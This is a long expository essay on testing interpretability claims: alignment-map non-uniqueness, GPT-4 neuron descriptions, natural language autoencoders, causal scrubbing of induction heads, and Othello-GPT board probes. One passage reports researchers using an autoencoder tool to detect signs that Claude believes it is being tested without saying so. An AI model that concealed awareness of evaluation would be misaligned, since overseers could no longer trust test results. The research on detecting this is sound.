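The versions differ in their variables, in where those variables are located, and in scope. The earlier test can tell them apart. It patches in the head's output from the prompt where Alice comes first and receives the milk. The table gives the answer each version predicts, assuming that the second head plays no part in the name and order versions.

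| Intervention | Name | Order | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch this head | Alice | John | Mary |
| Patch both heads | Alice | John | Alice |
| Patch both heads, with a longer name in place of "Alice" | The longer name | John | No prediction |

Patching one head is enough to distinguish the three versions. If the answer stays "Mary", the name and order versions are false, but the shared version is still possible. A researcher who had considered only the name version would wrongly conclude that the head plays no part in copying names.

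The name version is also stronger than the original sentence. The head in the earlier patching example copied a name but left the network's top answer unchanged, so it would fail this version.

### How many versions can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether a strict enough test would rule out all but one version, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, which they searched in two ways, has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR perfectly.

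In the first search, they tested every subset of the network's neurons and connections as a standalone circuit, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations and together computed XOR. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

One neuron can count as several gates, depending on the cutoff between "off" and "on". Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, so that its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if the cutoff is 0.5 and "A and B" if the cutoff is 1.5. The activations are the same in both cases, and nothing in them favours either cutoff.

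In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started with algorithms and looked for places in the network that might implement them. They tried the algorithm above and a rival that computes "A and not B" and "B and not A" and then checks whether either is true. The two are incompatible accounts of the intermediate steps, because the rival's intermediate values differ between (0,1) and (1,0), whereas $P$ and $Q$ are the same for both inputs. Yet both algorithms achieved an IIA of 1, and the researchers found 159 perfect alignment maps for the two.

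As hidden layer size increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment map, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model performs far more than four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

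The counts can also exaggerate how varied the surviving explanations are. For another XOR network, an appendix gives results for 56 formulas that all compute XOR correctly. Only four had a perfect alignment map, and all four combine "A or B" with "not (A and B)", differing only in where they put the negations and whether they repeat a step. The rival built from "A and not B" is not among them. The algorithm in that network was therefore close to unique, although its location remained ambiguous because either of two neurons could stand for "A or B".

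How much a failed test refutes therefore depends on how thoroughly the researcher has searched. Suppose someone says of this second network, "It first works out whether at least one input is on", tests the one neuron in the first hidden layer that does not fit, and gets a poor score. The sentence is still true on two other maps, so the failure is only weak evidence against it. The failures of the 52 formulas are stronger evidence, because Méloux and colleagues had tried every available location for each. Nobody can search a language model that thoroughly, so most failed tests on language models are weak evidence too.

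### Is one explanation enough?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that explanations need not be unique as long as they are useful. If two alignment maps both let an engineer predict the network's output and change it at will, it may not matter which one they use. The paper mentions a dispute in which defenders of a method for finding alignment maps argued that its explanations, whatever their flaws, still allowed prediction and control.

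This answer is reasonable for an engineer, within limits. Two explanations that agree on every tested intervention can still disagree on untested inputs, so someone has to check whether each is useful for every new purpose. The answer is less satisfying for anyone who asked how the network works. Choosing the simplest explanation does not resolve that question either, because in these experiments more than one explanation remained under that criterion.

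In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a network's own computations already contain an explanation of its behaviour. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the activations at each layer, so producing the same outputs is not enough. If they are right, one of two explanations with perfect scores may still be better than the other. But the steps of an algorithm are things like "at least one input is on", and comparing these with activations requires an alignment map. Much of the original problem came from having to choose that map.

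### Testing a sentence about a neuron

Writing an algorithm and a map by hand for every neuron in a language model would take far too long. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work, with explanations written in prose. They showed GPT-4 some text together with the activations of one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description and some text to estimate how active the neuron would be at each token. Each description's score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations.

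OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, though the vast majority scored poorly.

One of the descriptions reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It contains no numbers, so GPT-4 supplies the ones needed for a correlation when it simulates the neuron. In doing so, it picks one formal version of the sentence. Suppose the neuron responds only to periods. The table compares two simulations of it, using invented numbers.

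| Token | Neuron | Narrow simulation | Broad simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.` | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| `?` | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| `!` | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| `the` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `cat` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with the neuron | | 1.00 | 0.41 |

Both readings are fair. With a pass mark of 0.8, the description passes or fails depending on how the simulator interprets "specifically". On text without question marks or exclamation marks, both simulations would score 1.00, so the test would not distinguish the two readings. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives a similar example of a component that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it can still get a high correlation.

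In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter test to 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a set of words and phrases, and interpreted it to mean that the neuron's activation is above zero for everything in the set and for nothing else. GPT-3.5 acted as the formaliser by listing 20 members of each set. They also collected text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered it.

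The neurons responded to 64% of the words and phrases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of what the neurons responded to. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with neurons at random. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to "days of the week", but it responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence and not to "Thursday" in another.

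High scores from GPT-4 were no guide to which descriptions would do well, as their correlation with F1 was −0.1. Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. The GPT-4 score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description says "2000 and 2001". If a share $p$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the error is

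$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

For a word found in one excerpt in 10,000, that is 0.05%.

Vague wording cannot account for all the errors, because Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from their tests. Some errors may come from using zero as the cutoff. Bills and colleagues had aimed to describe what activates a neuron most strongly, and a description can do that correctly but still be wrong about weak activations. The low F1 refutes the version of the claim in which any activation above zero counts.

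In the second test, the researchers treat the same descriptions as causal claims. If a neuron represents years, its activation should affect the network's output about years. The researchers give the network "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is", and see whether the answer changes to 2001. They ran these interchange interventions for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, on groups of neurons whose descriptions fitted the concept best. In most tasks these groups did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Groups chosen by how closely their activations tracked the concept did much better. No single neuron changed the network's behaviour in any task.

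So one sentence can pass GPT-4's simulation test, do moderately well when read as a set of words, and fail as a causal claim. The causal failure is serious for anyone who wants to edit a model by changing the neurons GPT-4 picked out. It is weaker evidence against Bills and colleagues, because OpenAI had already said that the method describes correlations, not downstream effects. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that responds to periods might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

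Huang and colleagues suspect that explanations should not be about single neurons or written in English. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear what "pizza and related food items" excludes. They would prefer explanations in something like a programming language. That would settle what a description means before the test, although someone would still have to decide whether it matches the intended meaning of the English sentence.

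### Tools that turn activations into text

Work in 2026 went further in the direction of prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models at Anthropic. One model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, measured as the fraction of variance explained:

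$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original vector, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The Anthropic tools reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor, like GPT-4 as a simulator, turns a sentence into numbers to compare with the network's. But it is trained together with the verbaliser, so it can learn to recover the right vector from a false sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text's meaning to relate to the activation. To keep the descriptions readable, they start the training on summaries written by Claude.

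*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that a tool whose training started on false statements reached an FVE of 0.68 on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, against 0.70 for a tool trained normally. A judge model rated 99.3% of the first tool's statements implausible, but only 7.6% of the normal tool's statements were plausible by the end of training. Anthropic's tool for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did better, at 64% for statements about a text's theme and 24% for statements about details. One likely reason for the high FVE is that even the false descriptions usually quote the last word correctly. A tool trained only on the paragraph about that word reached 0.67.

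Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, much as a label can identify a box without describing its contents. Early results from the researcher Slava Chalnev, reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), fit this argument. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. A low fraction of variance explained (FVE) would not refute a description, because a description such as "The user seems upset" could be true and still capture very little of the vector.

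Other tests give better evidence that the descriptions carry information from the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the verbaliser on three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different word. The verbaliser gave a different answer for each copy, even though all three read identical text. Guessing at that text, which is commonly suspected to be all the verbaliser does, cannot explain the difference. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B usually inferred traits such as a writer's age group or native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the writing itself.

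Researchers can also edit a description to intervene on the model's activation. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced rabbits with mice in the description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme that fitted the edit.

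Even a successful intervention can fit several formal versions of a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to look for signs that Claude believes it is being tested but does not say so. These signs were more common in tests than in real use, became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and rose or fell when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking artificial prompts or the typical format of a benchmark would behave in the same way. The tool also flagged two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. Both were about designing evaluations, so the topic alone can trigger it. Researchers could try to separate the versions by collecting genuine requests that look like benchmark questions.

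### Agents that propose and test explanations

Language models can now also design the tests. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent that observes a component, writes a hypothesis about it in prose, plans an intervention, writes the code and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. They tried it on 84 small transformers derived from short programs, so the roles of their 163 components are known.

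With the better models of early 2026, the hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations, but the tests were weaker. Human raters scored each plan from 0 to 2 on whether it would actually test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 1.71, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.24, and 93% of its attempts succeeded.

In one example, an MLP in the first layer helps to detect spam by checking whether each word is a spam keyword. The agent hypothesised that this MLP detects spam patterns at particular positions by combining information from earlier tokens. The part about combining information was wrong, because an MLP works on each position separately. The agent planned to patch the MLP on spam words, disable one of its neurons, and look for a drop in performance. A drop would show that the MLP matters for detecting spam, but the plan did not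 test whether it combines information from earlier tokens.

The agent had formalised its sentence as a weaker claim, so a successful test would have left a false statement in the explanation. A faulty plan can also lead the agent to reject a true hypothesis. Once the agent decides that a result refutes a hypothesis, it treats that hypothesis as ruled out in the next round, even if the fault lay in the test rather than the sentence.

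## Induction heads: one description tested in five versions

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, reports experiments that tested different formal versions of one description on the same network and texts, with the same scoring method. The researchers started from the standard description of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Their first formal version scored badly, so they rewrote it four times.

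### The standard description

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The network reads the surname as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley", so it should predict "ley" next. On the standard description, this takes three steps.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the position after it. The position of the first "ley" now holds the information that "urs" came before.
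2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "urs". This query matches the key at the first "ley", because that key contains the information about "urs".
3. The induction head attends to "ley" and copies it, which raises the logit of "ley" as the next token.

Two heads are needed because a head compares only the vectors at two positions. Without the previous-token head, nothing in the vector at "ley" would show which token came before it.

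Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, conceded that the earlier definition had been "a bit vague". They had found some behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and had called the heads that showed them induction heads. Their new definition covers behaviour alone. An induction head is one that, when a random sequence of tokens is repeated, attends to the token that followed the current token last time and makes the network more likely to predict that token next.

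In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Alexandre Variengien complains that people who cite the two papers do not always acknowledge the difference. The definition by mechanism applies to toy models, and the definition by behaviour is useful but incomplete. Under the behavioural definition, a head can be an induction head even if it works in some unexpected way. The Redwood researchers tested the further claim that heads defined this way work by the three steps, and that claim can be false.

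### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing treats a hypothesis as a list of activations that one may swap between inputs without changing the network's behaviour. The researcher then makes the swaps and checks whether the behaviour changes. Formally, a hypothesis has three parts:

$$h = (G, I, c)$$

$G$ is a graph of the network's computations and the calculation of the score. $I$, the proposed interpretation, is a simpler graph. The correspondence $c$ maps each node of $I$ to a node of $G$.

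In an example from Redwood Research, each input contains three numbers. According to the hypothesis, node A checks whether the first number is above 3, node B checks whether the second is, and a later node checks whether either answer was yes. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A should have an equivalent activation on both inputs, and the researcher may copy it from one run to the other. The hypothesis does not mention the third number, so the researcher may replace it with the third number from any input. The algorithm works back from the output and makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run.

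The correspondence $c$ contains less information than the alignment maps used for interchange interventions. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that $c$ specifies which nodes match but not how to translate a value into an activation.

For induction heads, the researchers did not write the hypotheses out in full formal notation, which they found cumbersome for such simple cases. Their $I$ was in effect a copy of $G$ without the connections they considered unimportant, and every remaining node just passed on its input. The experiments therefore tested which connections matter, but not what the heads do with the information, which is largely what the standard description is about. Nothing in the formal version specifies that the induction head looks for a matching token or copies what it finds. A head that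 used the same connections to attend to the token after a rhyming word could have scored just as well. Chan and colleagues similarly consider ablations in general better suited to showing which components matter than what information those components process.

### How the score works

The network had two attention layers with eight heads each. The researchers identified two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first from their attention patterns. The researchers used web text and scored only predictions made after certain tokens, such as "urs", where repeating an earlier sequence is often a good strategy. They did not check whether repeating the sequence gave the right answer in each case.

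The score is based on the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over many predictions. A lower loss is better. The intact network had a loss of 0.160. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The two heads are therefore worth 0.053, and the score is the share of this that remains after the swaps:

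$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160} \times 100\%$$

where $L$ is the loss after the swaps. A loss of about 0.194, for example, gives 35%. Despite the percentage sign this is not a true fraction. It goes below zero if the swaps do more damage than replacing the heads' outputs altogether, and above 100% if they improve on the intact network.

### The five versions

The first version has a claim for each of the induction heads' inputs.

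- Queries come only from the embedding of the current token, which is the vector the network starts with at that position.
- Keys come only from the previous-token head, which always attends to the previous position.
- Values come only from the embedding of the token that the induction head attends to.

The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three at once. The last column of the table, which is not from their work, gives the product of the three separate scores.

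| Version | Queries | Keys | Values | All three | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Averaged heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Four free heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Same-token heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

**Averaged heads.** The standard version cuts the induction heads off from most of the first layer. But many first-layer heads attend partly to the current position, which changes the current token's vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads' matrices may be adjusted to that change. In this version, any first-layer head can carry information from the current token to the queries and values, and from the previous token to the keys. The first-layer heads' attention weights come from another text, so the induction heads cannot depend on how those weights vary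 with context.

The three-token version lets queries and keys draw on the current position and the two before it. An induction head could then respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" do in "Dursley". The researchers tried several sets of positions, and this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the improvement.

Three of the first-layer heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for instance, one of them attends to every earlier "Democratic". Attention weights from another text would direct these heads to the wrong positions, so the researchers stopped interfering with them and the previous-token head when calculating the queries and keys.

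This version has the highest score and is the least specific. Half of the first-layer heads are now exempt, so the hypothesis permits fewer swaps and has fewer ways to fail. A hypothesis that everything matters would permit no swaps and always score 100%. The researchers were happy with the 91% but not with how little the hypothesis specified. Redwood Research found the same trade-off in a transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, where two partial hypotheses scored 88% and 84% and a more specific one that combined them scored 72%.

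**Same-token heads.** The last version replaces the exemption with a claim that, for the queries, the three heads act as if they attended only to the current token. A head that attends to earlier copies of "Democratic" can still fit this claim, because first-layer heads receive only embeddings and every copy leads to the same output. To test the claim, the researchers calculated what the three heads would produce if they attended only to the current token, kept that part of the output and swapped the rest. The score for queries fell only from 98% to 97%, so the claim is nearly right. The total fell from 91% to 86%, mostly because the researchers had also returned the keys to the three-token version.

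The introduction to the detailed write-up gives a final figure of 89%, which comes from a sixth version in the appendix. The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In one text containing "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". The sixth version lists several such exceptions, including positions after "a" or "an". It allows swaps of the head's attention only between two exceptional positions or two ordinary ones. This raises the figure for the keys to 94% and the total to 89%. The researchers call the rule "clearly somewhat wrong" because it treats different exceptions as interchangeable.

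### What the 35% refuted

The first formal version uses the word "only" three times, but the three-step description doesn't use it at all. Saying that the keys use information from a previous-token head doesn't rule out their using other information too. The low total refutes the three "only" claims taken together, and the separate tests show that none of them is exactly right.

The claim about queries is the least accurate of the three. In every version, the total score is within about a point of the product of the separate scores for queries, keys and values, as though each part removed its own share of what was left. If that pattern holds, a perfect account of the queries would have raised the standard version's score from 35% to about 71%, compared with 46% for a perfect account of the keys and 40% for the values. Five versions are too few to establish the pattern, but they suggest that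 most of the loss came from the claim about queries.

The refinements raise the score from 35% to 86%. Of those 51 points, 37 come from better paths and 14 from a correction to the description itself. The averaged-heads version adds 27 points by giving information more ways to reach the induction heads, which still use the same tokens as in the standard description. The same-token version also adds a path, this time for the current token, and scores 10 points more than the three-token version. Only the move to three tokens, which adds the other 14 points, changes which tokens the heads compare. Adding the refinements in a different order might divide the points differently.

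The description therefore survives as an approximation. Elhage and colleagues had presented the pairing with a previous-token head as the "minimal way to create an induction head", and added that some heads can match further back. The Redwood researchers also asked some of the people behind the induction-heads work to guess the scores before hearing them, and the guesses were roughly right. These people evidently did not believe that the strict version was a complete description.

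There is also evidence for the description from a test that did not depend on "only". If induction heads need a first layer just to move information about the previous token into the keys, a network that gets this information another way should manage with one layer. Olsson and colleagues built such a network by mixing each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $k_j$ is the key at position $j$ and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. Ordinary one-layer transformers hardly improve at using earlier text to predict later text. With the mixed keys they did improve, and larger networks improved earlier in training than they otherwise would. This supports the part of the description about keys, though it doesn't show that nothing else goes into them.

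The other conclusion is that the description was false of this network and the researchers repaired it afterwards. Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood researchers, later wrote that the results showed that induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed". The repaired hypothesis needs three tokens instead of one and gives a role to first-layer heads that the description never mentions. The researchers also used the score to guide their changes, so it rose partly because they selected changes that raised it. Whether such a repair does more than improve the fit is a separate question.

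The simple circuit came from an error in the 2021 paper as well as from misreading by others. A software bug made a diagram in the paper show the induction heads taking input from a single first-layer head. The code measured the connection between two heads by the size of the product of their matrices, but it changed the order of multiplication to save time. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other preserves some of the product's properties but not its size. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also take input from a head that attends to the last several tokens. This partly answers the charge of repair after the fact, because it supports the move to more than one token with evidence from a different network than the one Redwood's researchers used.

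The first conclusion is right if the description is read as a summary of the main steps, and the second is right if it is read as a complete mechanism. Anyone who had read the 2021 account as complete had to give up that reading when it scored 35%. The 86% is harder to judge because the researchers had no pass mark. Shlegeris admitted to being "pretty confused" about what the numbers mean, and would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct at about 95%. Redwood Research also acknowledges that the method is inconsistent, because it permits only swaps that the hypothesis treats as exactly equivalent, while in practice researchers accept hypotheses that score less than 100%.

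How much the missing 14% matters depends on what the explanation is for. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion between Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Neel Nanda, argues that explaining the gist of a mechanism may be enough. That seems fair for someone who wants to know roughly why a network repeats names, but the gist would be a poor basis for predicting what the network does after an apostrophe.

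### Induction heads in larger models

Studies of larger models have found that induction heads vary in both where they attend and what they copy. Olsson and colleagues found an induction head in a 40-layer model that helps to translate. When an English, French or German version of the text appears earlier, the head attends to the word in it that corresponds to the next word. On random tokens, this head scored 0.85 for attending to the expected token but only 0.20 for copying it, while a head that repeats text literally scored 0.75 for attention and 0.89 for copying. The translating head meets the behavioural definition of an induction head, but "copies" is a poor description of what it does.

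Even literal copying has at least two versions, because a head might carry over one token or a whole word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates them by patching a head's output into a new text. If the patch makes the next copied token more likely, the head does some kind of copying. If it also makes the token after that more likely, the head probably carries the whole word. The researchers use this test to distinguish token induction heads from concept induction heads.

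The standard description also doesn't specify what an induction head does when the current token has appeared several times before, followed by a different token each time. Saanum (2025) studied this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. Some induction heads favour the most recent of these following tokens, and others favour the first. Some also depend on what came before the current token, much as in Redwood's three-token version. A formal version that requires heads to favour the most recent case would therefore fail for some heads, even though the standard description doesn't include that requirement.

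More recently, researchers at Anthropic traced an induction head that works on poetry and responds to approximate matches. They found that only the head's attention is approximate, and that it copies the token it attends to just as a literal induction head does. The standard description failed in a similar place in Redwood's two-layer network, where the claim about values recovered 90% of the loss and the claim about queries only 51%.

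## The concept a probe is trained to find: the board in Othello-GPT

Redwood's researchers rewrote their hypothesis about induction heads four times, mostly by changing what information could reach the heads. Another verbal claim was that Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the moves of a board game, represents the board. Changing only the labels used for linear probes raised their accuracy from about 75% to over 99%.

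### A network trained on lists of moves

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A player with no such move has to pass. A disc can change colour many times, so who placed it does not determine its current colour.

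In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares where players had placed discs, with one token per square. The data contained no board, rules or colours. The network learned to predict the next move, and on new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

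Othello-GPT had not simply memorised games. Othello has four possible first moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network without any of the games that began with one particular move. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. But a network might achieve this either by tracking the board or by combining many rules of thumb about which moves follow which. Li and colleagues trained probes to find out whether the activations represented the board.

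### Black, white or empty

The probes used the activations after a given layer to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer. On a network with random parameters, their best rate was 26.7%, so training the network had made only a modest difference. Always answering "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer, did far better on the trained network, with a best error rate of 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the random one.

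Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used the information the nonlinear probes had found. They chose a position and a disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that disc changed to the other colour. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers could otherwise restore the original colour. If the altered board allowed, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

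When Li and colleagues changed the activations, the average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left them alone. On altered boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. They concluded that the network had a representation of the board and used it, and that this representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine, yours or empty

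Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were almost perfect. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same contrast between the old and new labels in a network of the same size they had trained themselves. The table gives each study's accuracy at the best layer.

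| Study | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79.6% | 98.3% | not tested |
| Nanda and colleagues | 75.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 75.8% | not tested | 99.5% |

Hazineh and colleagues explain why the second labelling suits the network. People watching a game think of the discs as black and white, but the network has to predict moves for both players in turn. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. Swapping the colour of every disc and whose turn it is would leave the same moves legal.

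The new labels also made it easier to edit the board. Each linear probe gives a direction in the space of activations, such as "this square is mine". Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of that direction to the residual stream at each layer, instead of searching for an edit step by step. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method. Erasing a disc by adding the direction for "empty" left 0.02 errors. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, as one would expect if the network tracks "mine" and "yours".

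### Why the labels matter

A short calculation explains why linear probes can fail with one set of labels and succeed with the other. Take a single occupied square. Let $r$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be $+1$ on black's turn and $-1$ on white's. The absolute colour $a$, which is $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then the product of the two:

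$$a = r \times p$$

| Whose turn | $p$ | Whose disc | $r$ | $a$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | $+1$ | Mine | $+1$ | $+1$ | Black |
| Black's | $+1$ | Yours | $-1$ | $-1$ | White |
| White's | $-1$ | Mine | $+1$ | $-1$ | White |
| White's | $-1$ | Yours | $-1$ | $+1$ | Black |

Suppose that $r$ and $p$ are independent and that each is $+1$ half the time. Both then have an average of zero, and $r^2$ and $p^2$ are always 1, so

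$$\mathbb{E}[a r] = \mathbb{E}[r^2 p] = \mathbb{E}[p] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[a p] = \mathbb{E}[r p^2] = \mathbb{E}[r] = 0$$

Absolute colour is therefore uncorrelated with relative colour and with the turn, even though the two together determine it completely. A linear readout can only multiply $r$ and $p$ by fixed weights and add a constant. Its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a - w_1 r - w_2 p - b)^2\right] = 1 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 + b^2$$

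which is smallest when both weights and the constant are zero. The best linear readout thus ignores both inputs. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a probe to classify, gives the same result. Someone could choose a cutoff by hand that gets three of the four rows right, but no linear rule gets all four, because this is the XOR problem with different names for the values.

A nonlinear probe can solve it easily, since

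$$r \times p = |r + p| - 1$$

and a hidden layer with two units can compute the absolute value. The nonlinear probes may therefore have worked out the colours themselves from a linear code for "mine" and "yours".

The calculation also predicts the rough accuracy of a linear probe trained on the black and white labels. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, and a linear probe can detect it. In Li and colleagues' data, 53% of squares were empty. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of the rest would be right $53 + 47/2 = 76.5\%$ of the time, close to the figures in the first column of the earlier table.

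Real games are not perfectly balanced, which gives a linear probe slightly more information to use. For example, the disc just placed always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move. For that disc $r = -1$, so $a = -p$, and its colour depends only on whose turn it is.

### What the first failure refuted

The failure of the linear probes refuted one formal version of the claim: that at some layer, a single linear readout per square can distinguish black, white and empty on every turn. This version is still false. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test on the same network and got 75% accuracy, so, as they say, their results do not contradict the earlier ones.

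The condition "the same on every turn" is essential. On black's turns $p$ is $+1$, so $a = r$, and a readout for "mine" is also a readout for "black". On white's turns $a = -r$, so the same readout works with its sign reversed. Two linear probes, one for each player's turns, could therefore recover black and white, but a single probe trained on all turns cannot, because it would need opposite weights on the two players' turns.

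The linear probe's failure did not show that the network represents the board nonlinearly, because "black, white or empty" is not the only way to formalise "the board". The editing experiment could not have exposed the problem with these labels either. The player to move is fixed within a single position, so turning a black disc white is the same edit as turning "mine" into "yours", or the reverse, and it would work whichever labels the network's representation resembled.

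The failure refutes the sentence "Othello-GPT represents the board linearly" only if the board has to be described in terms of black, white and empty squares, as Li and colleagues defined it. If any reasonable description of the board will do, the sentence is true, because the mine/yours version passes.

The objection that the second reading rescues the sentence by changing its subject is weaker here than in Laudan's example of Elm Street, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions without losing anything. The rules of legal play also depend on relative colour, which was a reason to prefer the new labels regardless of the probe's score. The relabelling then led to a further, correct prediction that adding a single direction would edit the board. By contrast, researchers used the score to guide their repairs to the induction-head hypothesis.

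### How much a score of 74% shows

An accuracy of 75 or 80% might still look like partial success. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that such a number has no fixed meaning until one knows what a probe could have scored without the network's help. Let $T$ be the property that the probe has to predict, $I$ the full input to the network, and $O$ some simpler description of that input. Garg defines a floor and a ceiling:

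$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

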